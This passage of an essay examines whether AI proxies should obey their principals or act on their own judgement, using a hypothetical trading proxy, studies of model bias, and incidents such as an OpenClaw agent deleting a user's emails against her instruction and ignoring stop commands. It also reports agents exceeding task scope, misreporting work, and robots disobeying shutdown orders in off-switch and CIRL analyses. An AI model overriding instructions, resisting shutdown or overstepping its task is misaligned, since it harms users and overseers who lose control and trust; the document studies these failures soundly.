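The case of Margaret, another Republican, is more troubling. As her delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored yes at 85 and 90 and no at 50 and 40. Yes scores higher at any value of α, so patience doesn't explain the disagreement with Margaret. GPT-4o's reasons for these scores covered her health costs and her family's finances, but not her belief in self-reliance.

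Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without giving it a voter's biography. On contested policies, the trustees' votes moved towards that view.

| | Delegate votes matching the model's own view | Trustee votes, weighted to the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
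| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

On policies with an expert consensus, trustees usually agreed with the experts more than delegates did. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican voters' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees make better-informed decisions where experts agree, but more biased ones where they don't.

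The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The models' own views already matched the experts' on nearly all of these policies, so a trustee that only moved towards its own view would also have moved towards the experts'. GPT-4o mini didn't have a consistent view of people's interests. As a trustee, it voted to raise tariffs on behalf of 97% of the voters, but when the wording changed, it voted to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them. Fulay and colleagues suspect that this model was too weak to give stable scores. But the larger model from each company moved further towards its own view on contested policies than the smaller one did, so greater capability may not solve the problem.

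The experiment involved no real people, so it can't show whether the delegates predicted anyone's vote correctly or the trustees served anyone's interests. It does show how easily a model's own opinions can be mistaken for a judgement of someone's long-term good.

### Habermolt's delegates

Habermolt is a platform where agents interview their users and then debate for them. Its builders wanted the agents to act as delegates. An agent is not supposed to have views of its own, even when it ranks the statements that agents propose as common ground. If its user later changes an opinion or a ranking, the platform recalculates which statement wins.

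Even a delegate has to find out what its principal thinks, and the questions it asks can affect the answer. Low and Duys (2026), in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a ban on social media for under-15s. A parent leans towards the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

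Revising an agent's opinions should correct such errors, but Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform had ever done so. The platform had no way to distinguish users who were correcting the agent from those who had changed their minds. Correcting the agent's memory also didn't change its earlier opinions in similar debates. Low and Duys conclude that an agent whose user never comes back ends up reflecting the company that built its language model. Such an agent has a trustee's freedom, although nobody made it a trustee.

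They also concede that learning what someone would prefer is "a long way from holding a mandate". AI Frontiers stresses that people form their political views partly by arguing. If so, a user who stays away misses the discussion that might have changed their mind. Burke objected to separating the people who hear the arguments from those who decide. On Habermolt, the agent reads the arguments, but its user's opinion stays as it was at the last interview.

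### Six things a proxy could follow

Wants and interests each come in several kinds. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible goals for an AI system that serves a person. The table applies them to Ana's message.

| The proxy follows | What it might do tonight | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Sell everything, including the pension fund she forgot to exclude | Takes words too literally |
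| Expressed intentions | Sell everything in her trading account, which is what she meant | She may intend something unwise or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Hold, if she held through earlier falls | Past behaviour says little about rare emergencies |
| Informed preferences | Sell part, if she would choose that when rational and informed | Someone has to correct her actual preferences |
| Interests | Whatever leaves her best off, counting her sleep and independence as well as her savings | People disagree about what a good life contains |
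| Values | Refuse to sell on a secret tip, because it would be wrong | Someone has to choose the moral standard |

Gabriel's list has no separate category for earlier commitments, so it doesn't settle whether Ana's old rule or tonight's message should count as her instruction.

The best argument for looking beyond revealed preferences is that people adapt to bad circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's remark that someone with few opportunities may become "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than others. If a woman has been underpaid for twenty years, a proxy that negotiates her salary by copying her past requests will ask for too little.

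People can also have circular preferences. Suppose Ana would pay a small fee to swap fund A for fund B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. A proxy that acted on each preference could keep trating until the fees used up her savings. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that an AI aligned only with observed preferences of this kind would imitate a person's lack of oversight instead of supporting their actual interests. A trustee would stop trading, but so would a delegate that told Ana about the circle and asked her what to do.

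Gabriel favours moral principles that leave people free to direct an AI within limits, such as not harming others. Such limits would let a proxy refuse an order to sell on a secret tip, but not an order for an ordinary sale just because Ana might regret it.

### Preferences and values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that no kind of preference captures what people care about. The paper mostly uses "values" to mean the concepts people use to judge things, such as health or honesty, whereas Gabriel uses it to mean what is morally right. A preference ranks one option above another without giving a reason. Ana may have held her shares through earlier falls because she wants security in old age or because she admires people who keep their nerve. If she were offered a guaranteed pension in exchange for the shares, the first reason would favour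 accepting and the second might not. A model based only on her ranking can't predict whether she would accept.

One account describes a decision as having three steps. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another, and then decides. For groceries or travel plans, people can usually do the second step easily, so a single score can represent their preferences well enough. For harder choices, they may have no settled way to weigh the values. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may think neither option is better, but also not think they are equally good.

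Ana could be in that position tonight, choosing between security in old age and relief from worry. If only her decision settles how much each matters to her, the proxy has no existing preference to discover. This is a better argument for following her instruction than for acting as her trustee, since a trustee would have to settle the question for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise say that a good assistant should help people make informed hard choices and stay neutral about which option is best. But they also say that a person's values can take priority over immediate requests, which leaves room for a proxy to refuse a sale on the grounds of Ana's security.

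Defenders of preferences have tried to repair them by excluding choices made under addiction, correcting for known biases, or asking which preferences a person wants to have. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that each repair relies on ideas about good choices that come from outside the preferences. This seems right, since Ana's ranking of her options doesn't show that panic makes a choice count for less.

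A more practical reply is that values are hard to pin down. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) makes this complaint about Gabriel's definition and proposes treating values as the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are only a means to something else. A proxy could ask Ana which criteria she used in past decisions, although people don't always explain their choices accurately.

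Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want society to agree on the standard for what a good assistant does. That makes sense where a proxy might harm other people, but if the standard also determined when Ana's security outweighs her orders, other people would be deciding what she may do with her own savings.

### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. Critics would call a trustee proxy paternalistic because Ana owns the shares and has to live with the result. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper about training models from written principles, includes the principle that the model should explain any risks the person may not have considered and "then respect their choice", because substituting its own judgement would take away a decision that belongs to them.

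An obedient proxy can still be paternalistic if it talks its principal into giving different orders. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations, some with more than 200 exchanges, in which an AI told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating and careers. The users kept asking for its approval and often adopted its standards without thinking them through.

The best answer to the charge is that a choice made in ignorance may not express what the person wants. Suppose that selling tonight would trigger a penalty worth a third of Ana's savings, under a clause she has forgotten. A proxy that sold without mentioning the penalty would be obedient but careless. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), which deals with vulnerable users, says that overriding people's expressed intent undermines their autonomy, but that uncritical compliance "abdicates a duty of care". If the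 proxy mentions the penalty first, it helps Ana pursue her own aims without imposing a different idea of a good life.

This answer justifies pausing only long enough to inform Ana. If she replies that she knows about the penalty and wants to sell anyway, the proxy can no longer say that she is choosing in ignorance. As a defender of trustees could argue, fear sometimes works like ignorance, because it stops her from properly weighing what she knows. But the proxy would then have to judge how much fear is too much, and Fulay and colleagues' results suggest that its own opinions about investing would influence that judgement.

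Ana can also choose to have a trustee, as many people do when they give a fund manager discretion over their savings. She would be wise to have the proxy record its forecast of what she wants separately from its judgement of what is good for her. Then, if it made a trade it expected her to refuse, she could see that and ask why.

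## How personalised agents have failed their users

Ana's proxy is hypothetical, but since late 2025 real agents have traded, voted and handled email for particular people, and some have failed badly. A failure is evidence for stricter obedience if the agent ignored something its principal had said, and for a better model of the principal if the agent guessed wrong about what they wanted. Several of the best-documented failures are evidence for neither.

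### Agents that voted for students

In 2026, thirty Stanford undergraduates built agents to vote on their behalf. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*, an account by their teachers, describes two experiments. Before the first, the students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that these votes would later serve as a test. Each student then talked with an agent about their approach to voting. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Its system prompt included the student's answers, and it was not fine-tuned.

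When the agents voted on the same ten proposals, they matched their students 62% of the time on average. Free Systems compares this with 50% for coin flips, which is an easy standard to beat. If 20 of the 30 students had voted the same way on each proposal, an agent that always sided with the majority would have scored 67% without knowing anything about its student.

Two agents matched all ten votes. If every agent had a 62% chance of getting each vote right, there would be only about a 3% chance of two or more perfect scores among thirty, so these two were probably better than the rest. One belonged to a student who began with a paragraph on issues she cared about, such as labour and inequality. After about twenty questions, she noticed that the agent kept returning to subjects she had already covered. She asked it for ten questions that she would find really hard, and it moved on to gun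 control and healthcare. The other student answered only a few questions, but he told the agent to challenge his answers and responded to its occasional summaries of what it had learnt.

Both students who got perfect scores had made their agents concentrate on difficult questions instead of collecting easy answers. Other methods did not produce a perfect score, including one student's five long answers setting out rules and exceptions, and another's "constitution", which her agent wrote based on the newsletters she read. Two successes are too few to show that this method works, but they fit Li and colleagues' finding that a few revealing answers matter more than a long interview.

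A better model of the users' values would have prevented many of the wrong votes. Stricter obedience would have made little difference, because the agents mostly had to work out the votes from a conversation about principles. Some mismatches may not have been the agents' fault. The teachers admit that people in the class were unsure what they thought about many issues, and where they hadn't formed a preference, the agents had nothing to match.

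A week later, the agents met in a simulated legislature to vote on three of the most divisive proposals. Each had 100 tokens it could pay other agents to change their votes. The students could read their agents' reasoning but couldn't intervene. One agent voted against every one of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. Another changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most. That student suspected she had taught the agent her position without giving it enough to defend that position under pressure.

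Stricter obedience would have prevented both failures. There were only three votes, so each student could have told the agent how to cast them. The software already enforced deals between agents by casting a sold vote as agreed, whatever the selling agent wrote afterwards. It had no similar rule to make an agent vote as its student wished.

Fixed votes would also have prevented one of the better results. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens on the other two. The student thought this trade reflected his preferences better than anything else the agent did, although Free Systems says it may have been a fluke. An agent can't bargain like this reliably unless it knows how much each issue matters to its principal, and hardly any of the agents knew this.

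Gwern cites the agent that voted against its student as an example of what is wrong with generic chatbot personalities, which will do almost anything for anyone. An agent modelled more closely on the student might have done better. But nobody found out why the agent voted as it did, so the case is weak evidence for any particular fix.

### A snowboard he already owned

In Project Deal, an agent bought its principal a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned. It had judged his taste very well, which is why Anthropic found the purchase "a bit uncanny". Nothing suggests he had told it not to buy a snowboard, so following his instructions more strictly would not have helped. A more accurate model of his taste might well have led it to the same board. In preference-learning terms, the model was misspecified because it left out what he already owned. He could easily have supplied that fact if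 asked, but the experiment didn't let agents consult their principals.

In Project Deal, sellers who had asked their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference was about $1 and no longer statistically significant. Buyers who had asked for aggression paid about 56 cents more than other buyers, which was not significant either.

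Disobedience probably doesn't explain these results, because the agents could follow unusual instructions closely. One principal asked his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it kept up the act throughout its negotiations. But the experiment was too small to show that hard bargaining has no effect. The figures for buyers imply a margin of error of roughly $4 either way, so aggressive instructions could have saved them as much as $3 per item.

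The choice of language model had a clearer effect. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people, but only one run led to real exchanges. In two of the other runs, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same person sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and for $38 with Haiku.

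People with the weaker model didn't notice that they were getting worse deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance.

Haiku was a worse negotiator, so neither stricter obedience nor a better model of the principal would have closed this gap. The results also suggest that a principal's satisfaction is poor evidence that a proxy has done well. These participants could at least compare all four runs before ranking them, but an ordinary user never sees what another agent would have achieved.

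### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks through a person's accounts. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that she called the episode a "rookie mistake", because she had trusted a set-up that had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

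Yue said the agent had lost her instruction to wait. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches that limit, the software replaces the earlier text with a summary, which is called compaction. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. She wasn't certain that this was the only cause. She had earlier deleted instructions that told the agent to be proactive, and wondered if she had missed one.

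*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident 100 times with a similar instruction and an open model. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it received a message that told it to continue but didn't authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with two of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13. Losing the instruction therefore seems to be the main cause, but the agent sometimes disobeyed even when the instruction was still in its context.

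In wider tests, the compaction methods that Wang and colleagues studied kept an average of only 17% of such instructions. Stronger models do better. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents, and found that 81% of users' instructions survived the next summary. The losses were uneven, however:

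| Type of instruction | Lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a summary tends to keep what the agent needs to continue the task, and an agent can continue without knowing what it must not do. It can also use its own files to work out much of what to build, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. In a separate test, a programming task came with three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted about one rule on average, and the tenth about two, because each summary was based on the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

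Ana's rule never to sell in a falling market is a prohibition, and she gave it only once, five years ago. If her proxy kept its instructions only in a running summary, it could easily have lost the rule by tonight. It would then sell without reminding her of what she had written.

An agent can't obey an instruction it no longer has, so making it more obedient here means keeping better records of what the user said. Wang and colleagues had a second, smaller model read only the user's messages, list the standing constraints and attach the list to every summary. The list preserved more than 90% of the constraints. When the researchers then asked the main model to choose between an action that respected the constraint and one that didn't, it chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time.

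Gwern draws a different lesson from Yue's case. Once the instruction was lost, deleting emails was a reasonable thing to do for some user, and a generic chatbot acts without regard to which user it has. A model trained to resemble Yue would keep its information about her in its weights, where compaction can't remove it, and might have predicted that she would want to check first. But Yue had asked which emails to delete. Even if the model had immediately deleted exactly the emails she would have picked, it would have taken a decision that she had kept for herself.

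AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* adds that the agent failed to obey repeated commands to stop. Those commands were new, so the loss of an earlier instruction doesn't explain why the agent didn't follow them. A more obedient agent would have stopped, but a stop button that doesn't depend on the model would be safer.

### An unexpected dating profile

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, wanted to see what his OpenClaw agent could do. He told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. According to *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, the agent made him a profile on MoltMatch, where agents look for partners for their users, and started screening potential dates. Luo said he was looking for love, but the profile didn't show who he really was.

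Strict obedience would not have prevented this, because a dating site is literally another platform. With a better model of Luo, the agent would have written a more accurate profile. It would also have been more confident, correctly, that he wanted a partner, which might have encouraged it to go ahead.

The agent should have read its instruction more sensibly, as agency law expects of human agents. Few people would take an instruction to join a social network for AI agents as permission to look for a partner on someone's behalf. Luo's wish for a partner didn't give that permission either, and the agent could have asked him for it.

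### A clone that advised her son

*Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist who travelled a lot for work, made a chatbot version of herself for her 15-year-old son. She gave it screenshots of their text messages and documents about her values and the family's rules, and encouraged him to ask it for advice. When he asked how to convince his mother to let him visit a coffee shop in Chicago, its answer began, "Your mom very much values new experiences."

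Tech Times UK's *Mom's AI Clone Was Used Against Her* (2026) says he used this advice to persuade Baldeo. She first felt "manipulated by my own reasoning", although she also thought it a clever use of the chatbot. The harm was slight, since a teenager might get the same tip from an aunt, and Baldeo still made the decision herself.

The same weakness would matter more if the person asking were less friendly. Ana's brother could ask her proxy how to word his request for another loan. A better model of Ana would make the advice more effective and therefore more dangerous. Stricter obedience would help only if Ana had thought to forbid such questions and the proxy put her instructions ahead of her brother's. Baldeo's clone treated the boy as its user because she had set it up for him.

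Refusing to give advice on persuasion wouldn't fully solve the problem, because someone could ask what Ana would say to a request and reword it until the predicted answer was yes. The proxy's designer would have to restrict who can question it and about what, or at least show Ana the questions. Some principals welcome this kind of use. Jeremy Allaire chose to open his double to employees, and presumably knows that they may rehearse their pitches on it.

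### What users complain about

These cases became known partly because they were striking or funny, so they don't show which failures are typical. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader survey. The researchers collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. They looked for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user hadn't expected, and left out complaints that the agent lacked the ability.

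Mittal and colleagues began by reading 120 posts themselves. They then had a language model search larger and larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, until it found no more. This produced 23 categories in seven groups. A language model then sorted the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a check against human readers, 95% of the labels it assigned were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures.

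The table gives each group's share of the failures. The last column is not part of the taxonomy.

| Group | Share | Example | Would stricter obedience help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | Runs on without making progress | Only if the user set a limit |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction | Usually |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports work it never did | No |
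| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | Changes things outside the task | If the user made the boundary clear |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | Agrees with the user against the evidence | No, and it could make this worse |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals customers' names | Only if the user forbade it |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Marks a complaint as resolved before the customer agrees | No |

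Agents violated explicit instructions in 863 cases, or 13.0% of all failures. They went beyond the scope of the task in 498 cases (7.5%) and took consequential steps without asking in 276 (4.2%). Users complained in only 81 cases (1.2%) that an agent had asked when it should have gone ahead. These figures support paying closer attention to what users say.

None of the 23 categories covers an agent misjudging its principal's tastes, so they can't show how often this happens. The category is probably missing because most of the posts are about coding, and a coding agent seldom needs a model of its user's character. An agent that trades or votes for someone depends on such a model much more, so it may fail more often in the way the Stanford agents did.

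The counts are also a poor guide to how common each failure is. Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users and asked which ones they had experienced. Their answers were unrelated to the frequencies on Reddit. For example, agents giving in to the user against the evidence made up only 1.4% of the failures reported on Reddit, but 15 of the 17 people asked about this failure had experienced it.

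The same users tended to rate a failure as more serious the harder they thought it would be to notice. Some were rating failures they had never experienced, so part of this pattern may reflect fear of the unknown. But Project Deal's participants did overlook their losses, and Yue didn't find out what her agent was doing until it had started deleting her emails.

Over the 18 months the posts cover, adherence failures fell from 31% to 21% of the total, while the share of termination and resource failures rose. The falling share doesn't prove that agents disobey less often, since other complaints may have grown faster. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions, and that people have responded by giving them longer and more complicated tasks.

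## When a proxy should ask

In Milli and colleagues' model of orders, the robot could only obey or override. Ana's proxy can also ask her a question first. Asking takes time and attention, and her answer may be no better than her order, but asking often serves her better than obeying or overriding.

### What an answer is worth

In the simple version of Ana's case, she either is a saver or needs cash. The right choice is worth 2 to her and the wrong one is worth 0. A proxy that starts 90% sure she is a saver is still 55% sure after she orders a sale. If it doesn't ask, its best choice is to hold, which is worth 1.10 to her on average (2 × 0.55). If it asks and she answers correctly, she gets 2, so asking is better when the burden on her is less than 0.90.

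More generally, a correct answer adds 2 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the proxy's confidence in its best guess. At 95% confidence, that is 0.10. If interrupting Ana subtracts 0.05, the proxy should stop asking once it is more than 97.5% sure.

Her answer may also be mistaken. The table starts from the same 55% and leaves out the cost of the interruption.

| Ana's answer | Average worth after asking | Gain over the best guess |
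|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| Wrong 12% of the time, like her orders | 1.76 | 0.66 |
| Repeats her order half the time, otherwise wrong 12% of the time | 1.33 | 0.23 |
| Always repeats her order | 1.10 | 0 |

If the principal gave the order out of fear, she will probably repeat it when the proxy asks, "Are you sure?" The proxy is more likely to learn something new by asking about her reasons, such as whether she needs the money this year.

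An answer is worth having only if it could change what the proxy does. Suppose Ana is more erratic, with β = 2. After her order to sell, the proxy is still 77% sure that she is a saver, and a second "sell" would lower this only to 55%. The proxy would hold whatever she answered, so by its own calculation it has no reason to ask, and Ana would find it very hard to correct.

The case for overriding an instruction is weaker when the proxy can ask first. With the original numbers, a proxy that always obeys the principal earns an average of 1.76, and one that always holds, regardless of her orders, earns 1.80. A proxy that checks every order to sell and follows her answer earns 1.93, even if her answers are wrong as often as her orders. It asks about one time in five. It does better than the proxy that always holds unless each question costs her more than about 0.66, and it never acts against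 her latest instruction.

Delay matters more for a proxy that would otherwise obey. If the proxy starts out 80% sure that Ana is a saver, her order to sell lowers this to 35%, and selling at once is worth 1.30. The market may fall further while the proxy waits for a reply. Even if she answers correctly, asking is better only if a late sale would still be worth at least 0.92 to her when she needs cash, compared with 2 for an immediate sale. In a fast crash, a proxy that thinks she probably needs cash should carry out her order.

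The proxy should also consider whether Ana could undo a mistake. If she could reverse either wrong choice tomorrow with a loss of 0.3, a correct answer would be worth only about 0.14 to the proxy that is 55% sure, instead of 0.90. This is why an agent can reasonably move a file without asking but should ask before permanently deleting it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a more drastic form of the same problem in *The Off-Switch Game*. They asked whether a robot has any reason to let a human switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Their robot instead tries to do what is best for the human, without knowing exactly what that is.

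The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human. It can act at once without asking her, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. She knows *U*, and if she is perfectly rational, she allows the action only when *U* is not negative.

Suppose Ana's proxy is considering a trade that she hasn't mentioned. It sees a 70% chance that the trade is worth 2 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −3. Trading at once is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3, or 0.5. If the proxy proposes the trade and Ana judges it correctly, she allows the good trade and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 1.4. The gain from waiting, Δ, is

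Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) }

The first term is the benefit the proxy would miss by never making the trade, here 1.4. The second is the harm it would do by always making it, here 0.9. The smaller of these is the gain from asking, compared with the better of those two policies. This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the proxy thinks the trade could be either good or bad. The proxy would gain nothing by waiting for a power cut instead, because a power cut is as likely to stop a good trade as a bad one.

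The argument depends on the human deciding well. If Ana makes mistakes at β = 1, she blocks the good trade 12% of the time and allows the bad one 5% of the time. Waiting is then worth 1.19, still much better than the 0.5 from trading at once. But if the proxy is 95% sure that the trade is good, trading at once is worth 1.75 and waiting only 1.67, so it has a reason to bypass her.

Sometimes that is the right result. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a proxy that is confident in its own forecast and convinced that Ana is panicking would treat her in much the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance a designer has to find. A robot that is too sure of what the human wants has less reason to let an irrational human stop it, while one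 that is too unsure asks so often that it is of little use.

### When the proxy becomes too sure

A proxy that keeps learning about Ana will usually become more confident and have less reason to ask. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an AI defers to people only because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. It can learn what they know by watching them, and once it has learnt all it can, it has no reason to defer.

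The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute using the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Its uncertainty about the colour gives it a reason to ask about that, but not about whether to make paperclips, which it has no doubts about.

A proxy may still need to ask Ana when it is confident about what she wants, because a model can learn all it can from the evidence and still be wrong, as the paperclip example shows. Even a correct forecast wouldn't give the proxy the authority to decide for her. A defender of this approach can reply that an AI which has learnt people's preferences perfectly does no harm when it stops asking, and that it would be strange to demand permanent doubt from a system that learns from evidence, since any such system eventually becomes confident. This reply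 works if the model is correct and the only aim is to get Ana what she wants.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of how a single programming error can affect a robot in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 54 to the people it would harm.

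The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because it calculates that this is better for everyone. The disaster happens in 5% of games, for an average loss of 2.5 per game. Nobody can win more than 2, so the human loses on average however she plays. The robot treats an order to shut down as evidence too, and disobeys it.

Carey's argument also applies to the check that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which a robot obeys ten orders and tests whether its model can explain them. Suppose Ana's proxy records "sell at any price" and "sell above a minimum price" as the same action. Its model would explain her first ten orders perfectly, so the proxy would pass the test, but it could then sell her shares at very low prices.

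*Human Control* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a robot of this kind will shut down when it should. One is that the human never asks for a shutdown that isn't needed, and another is that the robot knows what the human has observed. Ana's proxy can't count on either. She may give an order in error, and she may have read a message from her brother that the proxy hasn't seen.

### Obedience as a fixed constraint

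Designers can instead require the proxy always to obey some orders, without calculating whether it should. In Carey's game, this restores a good result. The human orders the safe action and shuts down any robot that does something else. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

The rule fails if the robot can avoid situations in which the human can shut it down. A faulty robot will avoid them, and the human again loses on average. If the designer offers the robot a large reward for shutting down, working robots shut down too and the human gains nothing. If the reward instead equals exactly what the robot would have received by carrying on, the robot will still avoid the off switch if it can gain even slightly by doing so.

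Carey concludes that a small, separate module should watch for shutdown orders and overrule the rest of the system. Programmers could thoroughly check a module this small, and it would work even if the model of the human were badly wrong. The rest of the system must also have no reason to disable it.

A trading proxy could have a similar module for any clear order about Ana's own account. If she confirmed "sell everything", the module would send the order to the exchange even if the model predicted a 99% chance that she would regret it. The proxy could still use the model to interpret unclear orders, suggest questions and act where she had said nothing.

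Such a rule would carry out Ana's mistaken orders. It would also obey a thief who had her phone, so the module would have to check who was giving the order. In the example above, if the model is accurate, always obeying earns 0.17 less on average than asking first. A proxy can recover that loss by asking before it obeys, if asking is little trouble. Extending the rule to every decision would defeat the purpose of giving the proxy any autonomy, as Carey notes of a robot that defers whenever it could shut down. If Ana had to approve each routine purchase, she could just as easily make it herself.

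### What users want

How often a proxy should ask depends partly on how much its principal minds being asked. Wheeler and colleagues asked each of their 289 participants about nine of the 45 possible uses, and how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Participants chose "the entire amount" in 15% of their answers and "none" in 16%. For communication, 25% wanted the AI to do everything, while for mental health and emotional support, 32% wanted it to do nothing. Opinion was divided on personal finance, where 17% wanted it to do everything and 19% wanted it to do nothing.

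Participants who wanted some automation also described how the AI should do the task. One wanted it to find times for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues call this preference "bounded autonomy", but the term overstates the evidence, since only 8.8% of the descriptions explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision for the user. The question didn't mention approval, however, so some people who would want it may not have thought to say so.

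People may feel differently once an agent has acted for them. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, the program that deleted Summer Yue's emails, for five everyday tasks. One task was to have it write and send an email to a professor. Afterwards, the students rated how much they had wanted the agent to ask before acting.

| Task | Wanted the agent to ask first (1 to 5) | Success of the result (1 to 5) |
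|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 2.85 | 4.80 |
| Write and send an email | 4.65 | 3.70 |
| Compare internship offers | 2.50 | 4.70 |
| Plan a schedule | 2.55 | 4.30 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 2.40 | 4.80 |

All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as a risk of the email task, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, because the students regretted the agent's acting without their approval more than what it produced. Checking the assignment had higher stakes, but there the agent only gave advice, which the student could verify, whereas an email reaches someone else and can't be recalled.

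The result counts against the view that an instruction is always enough, because the task had included sending the email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. The students had authorised an email they hadn't read, and a preview would have let them approve its wording. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so some of their discomfort may have been about its quality.

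A short confirmation before Ana's sale would fit this pattern, since the sale would also be hard for her to undo. The proxy could show her what it was about to sell and roughly what she would receive, neither of which her two-word message specified.

Other evidence suggests that how much people delegate depends more on the person than on the task. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 50 students an AI assistant for 16 tasks in a web application, such as editing a post or deleting a user. The students didn't avoid using the assistant for deletions, and differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used it. The students had nothing of their own to lose if a deletion went wrong, so the study may understate how much people care about risk. Still, the finding is a reason to let each principal decide how often the proxy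 should ask, instead of setting one level for everyone.

### Learning which questions to ask

A proxy can waste its principal's time by asking about everything, or miss many of their preferences by never asking. In *ADAPT*, Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) measured both effects with an agent that made breakfast in a text simulation. Language models played the users, who had preferences such as oat milk in their coffee or cereal in the bowl before the milk. The agent knew none of these preferences at the start.

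| Agent | Questions per task | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 28.6% |
| Ordinary language model | 2.3 | 34.3% |
| Trained to ask useful questions | 9.5 | 42.9% |
| Asks before every action | 22.4 | 50.8% |
| Knows the preferences already | 0 | 65.5% |

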